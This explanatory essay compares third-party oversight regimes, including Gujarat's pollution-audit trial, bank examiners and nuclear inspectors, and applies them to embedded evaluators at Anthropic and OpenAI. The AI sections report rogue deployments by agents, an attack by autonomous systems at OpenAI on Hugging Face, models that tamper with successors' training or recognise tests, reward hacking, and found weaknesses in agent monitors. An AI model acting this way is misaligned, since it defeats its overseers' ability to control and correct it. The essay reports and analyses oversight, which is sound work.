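### Auditors hired by factories

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered outside audits of polluting plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). From 1996, each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

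*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards in this system. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, so a lenient auditor could expect more work than a strict one. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (under $500) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

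The researchers sent independent engineers to take the same measurements again. For particulates, the fine solid matter in boiler smoke, the two sets of readings were very different:

| Particulate reading | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Over the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just under it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Well under it | 20% | 22% |

An auditor could keep the client out of trouble by inventing a reading just under the limit, which was cheaper than documenting a very low one. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

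### The Gujarat trial

The economists ran their trial with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
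- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant. To compare pollutants measured in different units, they divided this difference by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how much those readings varied. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two numbers. A score of 0 meant the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

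A regulator can make cheating risky by repeating only some of an auditor's measurements. If each visit has a 20 percent chance of such a back-check, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits has an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding back-checks altogether. But pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of fraud, and a score based on many readings is fairer to the auditor.

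### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the new system, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent to about 5 percent. Some cheating probably continued, because 39 percent of the auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at plants in the new system, so they apparently already knew how to audit accurately, and the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

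About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their most extreme readings are capped. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research centre behind the trial, reports that plants reduced "emissions of air and water pollutants by 28 percent", which overstates the evidence that air pollution fell.

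The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's enforcement practices help explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50 percent. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An AI evaluator might have a similarly limited effect if no regulator acts on its reports, however honest they are.

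### Why the changes may need each other

The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed or whether paying auditors from a central fund would be enough by itself.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts support each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent readings or take a bribe from the plant. Without random assignment, auditors could still attract customers through a reputation for leniency. If the fee did not cover the cost of an audit, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip measurements.

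The evidence on two parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution under that system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

The old system also barred plants from keeping the same auditor for more than three years, but they could replace one lenient auditor with another. Rotation does little for independence if the organisation under inspection chooses each successor.

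### What happened when the reform spread

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the original system, also had to approve it. The reform took effect across the state in 2015. Software now assigned auditors at random, and plants paid a fixed fee.

3ie found that, as of 2019, officials had not introduced the back-checks and were still reviewing the audit reports instead of sending engineers to repeat the measurements. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain why. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but kept their old rules.

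India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 of Gujarat's audit reports for 2017 to 2019. The CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution, found that only six had calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. Some readings did not match the regulator's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The public could not see the reports. The CAG concluded that these failings defeated the purpose of the scheme.

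The state government replied that the legal limits applied to concentrations, not total emissions. The CAG also did not measure how many readings were false, so we cannot tell whether auditors had gone back to reporting false readings. Back-checks would have helped to settle this. The state had abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018, leaving it with 505.

In August 2025, India adopted national rules for environmental auditors (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The rules require random assignment and bar auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit, but leave the fees to later guidelines. They also allow auditors to do audits that companies commission themselves. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest from how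 auditors are paid. It also reports that nearly half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, so there may be too few officials to act on what the auditors find.

### Examiners inside large banks

A Gujarat auditor spent about three days a year at each plant. American regulators instead station some of their examiners inside the largest banks. Banking Exchange's *Beneath the resident examiner shift* explains that the original aim was to let examiners observe a bank's daily work.

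One of these regulators is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury. According to the OCC's *Examinations Overview*, national banks generally get a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months. The largest also get continuous monitoring by a dedicated team. The OCC had about 720 examiners for these banks in March 2018, according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

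Resident examiners can read internal documents, question managers and follow a problem for months. They work for the regulator, which can require a bank to fix unsafe practices and take enforcement action if it does not. An examiner cannot do this alone, because findings go through several layers of review. This review protects a bank from one examiner's mistake and makes corrupting any one examiner less useful, but it can also delay or weaken a justified criticism.

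Banks fund the OCC through compulsory fees, but they do not choose their examiners or pay them directly. This arrangement is similar to Gujarat's central fund. The OCC is still not completely independent financially, because a bank can sometimes switch from a national to a state charter, which changes its regulator and takes its fees away from the OCC.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants, usually at least two per site. Federal rules require the plant to give them office space and the same immediate access that its regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

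Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can visit a plant's control room, watch maintenance and read its records of faults. They normally report serious problems to their managers instead of ordering a shutdown themselves, but the NRC can order one. The NRC generally limits an inspector to seven years at a site.

Even with this access, inspectors can miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the high-pressure water inside. The corrosion had gone on for years even though the plant had resident inspectors. The NRC's own review found that the agency had failed to connect warning signs it already had.

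### Evidence that supervision lowers bank risk

It is hard to measure whether supervision makes banks safer, because regulators pay more attention to banks that already look risky. Simply comparing closely supervised banks with others could therefore make supervision seem harmful, much as comparing patients with healthy people could make hospitals seem dangerous.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found a way around this problem. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises banks through regional districts. The largest banks in each district get more of the supervisors' time, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk. A bank might therefore get extra attention in a district of small banks but not in a district of large ones. The researchers matched the largest banks in each district with similar banks that ranked lower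 by size in other districts.

The top-ranked banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, and suffered less when their industry did badly. Their growth and profits were no lower. However, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser reported in an earlier summary (2016) that shareholders in the more closely supervised banks had lower returns, in proportion to the lower risk.

Other researchers have compared banks in different ways, such as by their distance from their supervisor's office. A survey of this work on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reports that more intensively supervised banks have less volatile income.

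This is good evidence that supervisors' time is useful, although matching is less reliable than random assignment because two similar banks may still differ in ways the data do not capture. The 2020 study also measured how much attention supervisors gave a bank, not whether they were based there, so it does not show whether the same number of hours off site would have been as effective.

### Capture at the New York Fed

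*Capture* is an overseer's drift towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees. It can happen without bribery, and GAO lists other causes, including regulators' dependence on banks for information, the prospect of a job in the industry, and shared values that develop through repeated contact.

The New York Fed, a regional Federal Reserve bank, supervises many of Wall Street's largest firms. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate what its supervisors had done wrong. Beim's 27-page report described staff who were afraid to contradict their superiors, and managers who weakened findings through consensus and repeated vetting. Many interviewees thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference", according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014). One supervisor told the investigators,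 "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in."

Three weeks is much too soon for a five-year rotation limit to help. If the supervisor was right, newcomers were learning deference from their own colleagues as well as from the bank. Replacing examiners one at a time would not change that culture, since each newcomer would join the same team.

In Beim's account, layers of review helped to weaken findings. This complicates GAO's recommendation to use several layers so that no captured examiner can decide a case alone. GAO does say that the reviewers should have different perspectives and incentives, and that staff should record disagreements and be able to appeal. Without those conditions, an extra reviewer may also want to avoid an argument with the bank.

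The report became public through a lawsuit by Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner who had worked on Goldman Sachs. According to CU Times' *Fed to blame for 2008 financial crisis* (2014), Segarra said the Fed had fired her for doing what Beim recommended. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* notes that her dispute with her superiors involved findings critical of Goldman, and that a court later dismissed the suit.

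Segarra had secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues, and journalists published extracts in 2014. In one extract, Fed staff discussed a Goldman deal that some of them found questionable, and an employee worried that criticism might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. That concern is not necessarily corrupt, since an examiner who relies on a bank's openness has a real reason to protect it. But the public benefits little from examiners' access if they never use what they learn for fear of learning less next time.

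The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations, and the recordings came from one side of an employment dispute. The recordings are evidence about particular meetings and cannot establish how often examiners gave in. Beim's review is broader, but it relied on what staff said about their own workplace. Neither source contradicts the finding that more supervision lowers risk on average, since even a deferential examiner may be better than none.

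### Rotation and relocation

The OCC has long rotated examiners at large banks to keep them objective. In 2014, it announced a five-year rotation schedule and a cut in the number of resident examiners, according to American Banker's *OCC plans to rotate resident examiners at large banks*.

These changes followed a review led by Jonathan Fiechter, a former OCC official, with regulators from Australia, Canada and Singapore. The review also recommended bringing examiners together in a central office. American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks* argues that this would make examiners less isolated with a single bank's managers and let them compare notes and notice problems that several banks shared.

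The OCC later abandoned its efforts to move examiners out of the banks. Its head, Joseph Otting, cited the high cost of office space and the trouble of travelling to and from the banks, according to the investment site Zacks. He pointed to the rotation of examiners as evidence that the agency took regulatory capture seriously.

GAO thought the OCC relied on too few signs of capture. When the OCC assessed the risk, it considered only its media coverage and how often examiners changed banks, not how many staff moved to or from the industry. Examination teams also did not have to record the internal debates and conversations with banks that led to important decisions, and they had to delete drafts of key documents. An outsider might therefore be unable to tell whether a manager had softened a finding for a good reason. The OCC accepted one of GAO's nine recommendations, rejected five and took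 no position on the other three.

Rotation also removes examiners who know the bank. If an examiner needs a year to learn how a bank works, that year takes up a fifth of a five-year posting but a third of a three-year one. Staggering the postings helps. If a team of ten serves five-year terms and two members leave each year, eight people who know the bank remain to teach the newcomers, though they can also pass on the bank's excuses.

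Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial audits. They suggest assignments longer than a year for complex work, because an auditor has to spend time learning a client's books. A pollution auditor can start with little more than the right equipment and a list of chimneys.

### Changes in political direction

Examiners can be independent of a bank and still depend on their own agency's leaders. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve told its examiners in an internal memo to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on processes and documentation. Newsday reports that industry groups praised the change, while the previous head of supervision criticised it. A day after the memo, the new head, Michelle Bowman, announced a 30 percent staff cut in her division, according to Smith and Cowley (2025).

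Bowman argued that the change would make supervision more effective by focusing it on the most important risks. That may be true, but weak procedures can also be an early sign of a financial problem. Either way, the banks did not need to win over individual examiners to get lighter supervision, and rotation, central pay and separate offices do not protect against an instruction from the regulator's leadership.

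### Applying these lessons to AI

Gujarat's rules on assignment and pay would be fairly easy to copy. Some proposals would have AI companies pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign evaluators and pay them a fixed fee from it. An evaluator would then have less reason to please a company in the hope of more work. Random assignment would work less well with only a few qualified evaluators, since the same ones would keep returning to the same companies. A company might also hire away an evaluator who impressed it, as banks do with examiners.

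The trial also supports unannounced tests. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditor was coming and could have turned on their pollution controls for the day, but they did not know when to expect a back-check. An AI model may itself recognise a test, so hiding the test from the company would not be enough.

Back-checks are the hardest part to apply to AI. Two engineers can measure the same chimney within days of each other and compare the results with a legal limit. Some AI tests are just as repeatable, such as checking what share of dangerous requests a model refuses. But no instrument can measure the chance that a model will deceive its users next year, and no law sets a numerical limit for it.

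For a judgment like that, a second opinion can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that each of two evaluators has a 30 percent chance of finding. If their chances are independent, both will miss it 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and their matching reports will look like confirmation. They will probably both miss it more often if they use the same tests. Paying evaluators for agreeing would make things worse by giving each a reason to guess the other's answer instead of reporting an unusual concern.

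Evaluating an advanced AI model is more like examining a bank than auditing pollution, because it depends on judgment, confidential information and long acquaintance with a complicated organisation. AI companies have themselves compared the evaluators they host with bank examiners. Working inside a company is therefore likely to give evaluators both knowledge of it and familiarity with its staff. But a bank examiner has a regulator's legal powers, and an evaluator invited in by a company may not. Knowledge of an AI system may also go out of date sooner, since developers can replace a model within months.

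The benefits agency's individual refusals are more like the emissions from Gujarat's chimneys, because they can be checked a second time. An inspectorate could assign auditors at random, have a second team decide a fifth of their cases again from the original documents, and tie pay to accuracy. For an advanced AI model, a regulator could instead build a flaw into a test model and see which evaluators found it. This would expose careless evaluators, but it would test them only on flaws that the regulator already knew how to create.

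## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. The evaluators now in this role are there because the companies invited them, whereas bank examiners can enter a bank even if its managers object. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in the autumn of 2026. By then METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had spent much of the year testing how much AI companies would show an outsider, and how much of it the outsider could publish.

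### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined each company as a whole, including models that only the company's own staff could use. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and information about how staff used and monitored AI.

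METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious security measures. It expected this to change substantially within months.

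The companies could decide which of their secrets METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor changes in response. Some earlier agreements had allowed companies to review and approve METR's evaluation reports before publication.

METR acknowledged the weaknesses of this arrangement. Any company could have left silently before approving the use of its information, and the public might never have known that it had taken part. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who wanted to keep their clients' fees, METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it needs access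 that only the companies can give.

### Criticism of an Anthropic risk report

In May, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

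Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. This included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. If METR had published only a verdict, readers would not have learned that the original argument was weak.

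Because Anthropic planned to revise its report, METR published one review of the original and another of the expected revision, and told readers to start with the first. This made the original mistake harder to overlook once it was corrected. However, METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave certain non-public evidence out of the report.

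Some of METR's other work inside companies produced findings that the companies' engineers could act on directly. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, one from each, also found new weaknesses. A weakness in a monitor is easier to confirm than a judgement about catastrophic risk, because the company can repeat the attack and see whether it works.

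### Testing before the final model

In the summer of 2026, news broke that autonomous AI systems at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. The details shook the AI field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Chris Painter, the president of METR, later gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident.

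Outside evaluators had usually tested the final *checkpoint*, the saved version of a model that a company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, gives several reasons to begin testing earlier.

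Companies often use a model internally long before they release it. During that time, a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs and how staff respond to alerts. An evaluator who receives only the finished model cannot check any of this. Final tests are even less reliable when the model can tell that it is being tested.

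Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's, and to follow a model through training, testing and internal use. It also wants the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, an evaluator could publish a reassuring report and readers couldn't tell how little it had seen.

How early an evaluator needs to start depends on where the harm might occur. The benefits agency buys a finished model, so a careful test of that version could show how it treats claimants. But if an agent escapes while its developer is still training it, a test of the finished model comes months too late.

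### Amodei's essay and the White House Accord

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Each company would need some assurance that its rivals had slowed down too. Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.

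The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and the training that produced them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing them to supervisors stationed inside banks and committing Anthropic to hosting them whatever other companies do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day.

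By mid-October, Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the relevant commitment as partnering with independent external auditors or evaluators, which is much looser than what Amodei and Altman had promised. A company might comply with this wording by having an auditor test a finished model, without letting the auditor speak to its researchers or look at its training runs.

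### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's risk assessors do. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

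METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Amodei had promised that the company would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what belongs in them, even if METR thinks a detail is just embarrassing rather than commercially sensitive.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR accepts free access and computing from AI companies but no compensation for its assessments. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so losing one company's goodwill would not bankrupt it. These arrangements remove the financial incentive that distorted the Gujarat audits. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas the Gujarat trial assigned auditors at random.

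Under these terms, METR's main power is to publish. Anthropic does not have to delay a model even if METR objects to it, although a critical report might persuade customers, politicians or Anthropic's own staff to demand a delay.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the most detailed result so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report examines how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. If each model helps build a better one, progress could become too fast for anyone to oversee.

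The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's essay. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on training, computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that METR received more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

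Most of the team concluded that, on tasks where it is clear what a good answer looks like, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 between the new rate and the old one means that scores rose as much in one year as they would have in 1.9 years at the old rate.

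| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times | 17 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for choices such as which models to include and how to weight difficult tasks, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At the bottom of the range, progress had hardly sped up. METR said the figure might be lower with other developers' models because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

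Access to unreleased models made a difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. He notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 when METR added the newest internal models. METR also knew when each model had become available to most Anthropic staff, so it could put models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

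METR then considered what had caused the acceleration and confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about the size of AI's contribution, and one researcher thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

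In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

### A public report and a private one

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

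The public statement was technically true, since 1.97 is below 2, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the statement could lead readers to think the company was well below 2, and an outsider with only the public version could not have corrected that impression.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said she thought Anthropic had already passed the point that its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

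Readers learned of METR's doubts 113 days after 15 July. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it could have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months. METR was fast by the standards of a national auditor, but a warning about acceleration becomes less useful quickly if the acceleration is real.

### How to read a redacted assessment

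METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and explain where this mattered, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

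Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. This argument is serious because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the danger METR was studying, but it could also justify redacting almost anything informative about the subject. METR did not endorse the argument, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

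That reliance matters more because another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same hidden evidence. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

The public can treat METR's conclusion somewhat like a medical test result. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled. If METR would report a doubling 80 percent of the time when it had happened and 20 percent of the time when it had not, the report should raise the reader's confidence to 80 percent. If the evidence is so ambiguous that these figures are 60 and 40 percent, confidence should rise only to 60 percent. Readers who cannot see the evidence have little basis for deciding which pair of figures is more realistic.

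The benchmark analysis is therefore the part that outsiders can best debate, and by itself it is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's overall judgement is stronger, but it is expert testimony. It deserves some extra weight because METR questioned the company's public wording and reported disagreement within its own team, which an evaluator eager to please the company would have been less likely to do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also considers the central finding significant despite the redactions, but cautions that it may not apply to more complex real-world work.

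Anthropic could make the conclusion easier to trust without publishing its secrets by showing the same evidence to a second evaluator, who would write a separate assessment before reading METR's. This would be equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks, although two evaluators can share the same blind spots. Mowshowitz would rather compel disclosure, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see the full report even if the public could not.

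### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each would examine a different part of OpenAI's safety work.

METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Within agreed limits, it could set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, would help monitor and debug training. Its main audience would be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

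Apollo and Transluce published more detailed terms, which differ noticeably from METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| **Access** | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
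| **Limits on publication** | Anthropic can redact sensitive categories of information | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some employee statements | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them or their successors under control. The team will check whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal them. This focus matches Apollo's argument for starting early. Apollo also secured the right to explain how the conditions of its work affect its conclusions.

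Apollo's dealings with staff are more restricted. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage an employee with a complaint about a manager from contacting them. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from such discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

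Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the nonprofit research lab will work on site, without payment, from early December. It will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

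Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. This is a significant gap because Apollo's case for embedding rests largely on the danger from models the public has not seen. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, which is above the managers it deals with.

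The terms improve on METR's pilot in the spring in one respect. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but he argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. It did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and to Mowshowitz this looks like a retreat.

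Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An outsider who can read such messages may find a problem that nobody thought to mention in an interview. Von Arx also values conversations with employees, who can tell evaluators what they have missed.

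OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

That defence answers the charge that the programme is trivial, but not the charge that OpenAI broke its promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI could still keep Altman's promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

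A narrow assignment also has some advantages. METR's question about Anthropic's pace of research was so broad that even a careful answer ranged from 1.3 to 3. An evaluator who spends weeks on one training run may be able to reach a more definite conclusion, though readers could mistake a good result on that run for approval of the whole company.

### Social ties, staffing and power

Gyges argued in September that METR lacked the independence, staff and lasting authority to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The evidence on independence came partly from METR, which had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges observed that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

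Moving evaluators into the company's offices could strengthen these ties. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

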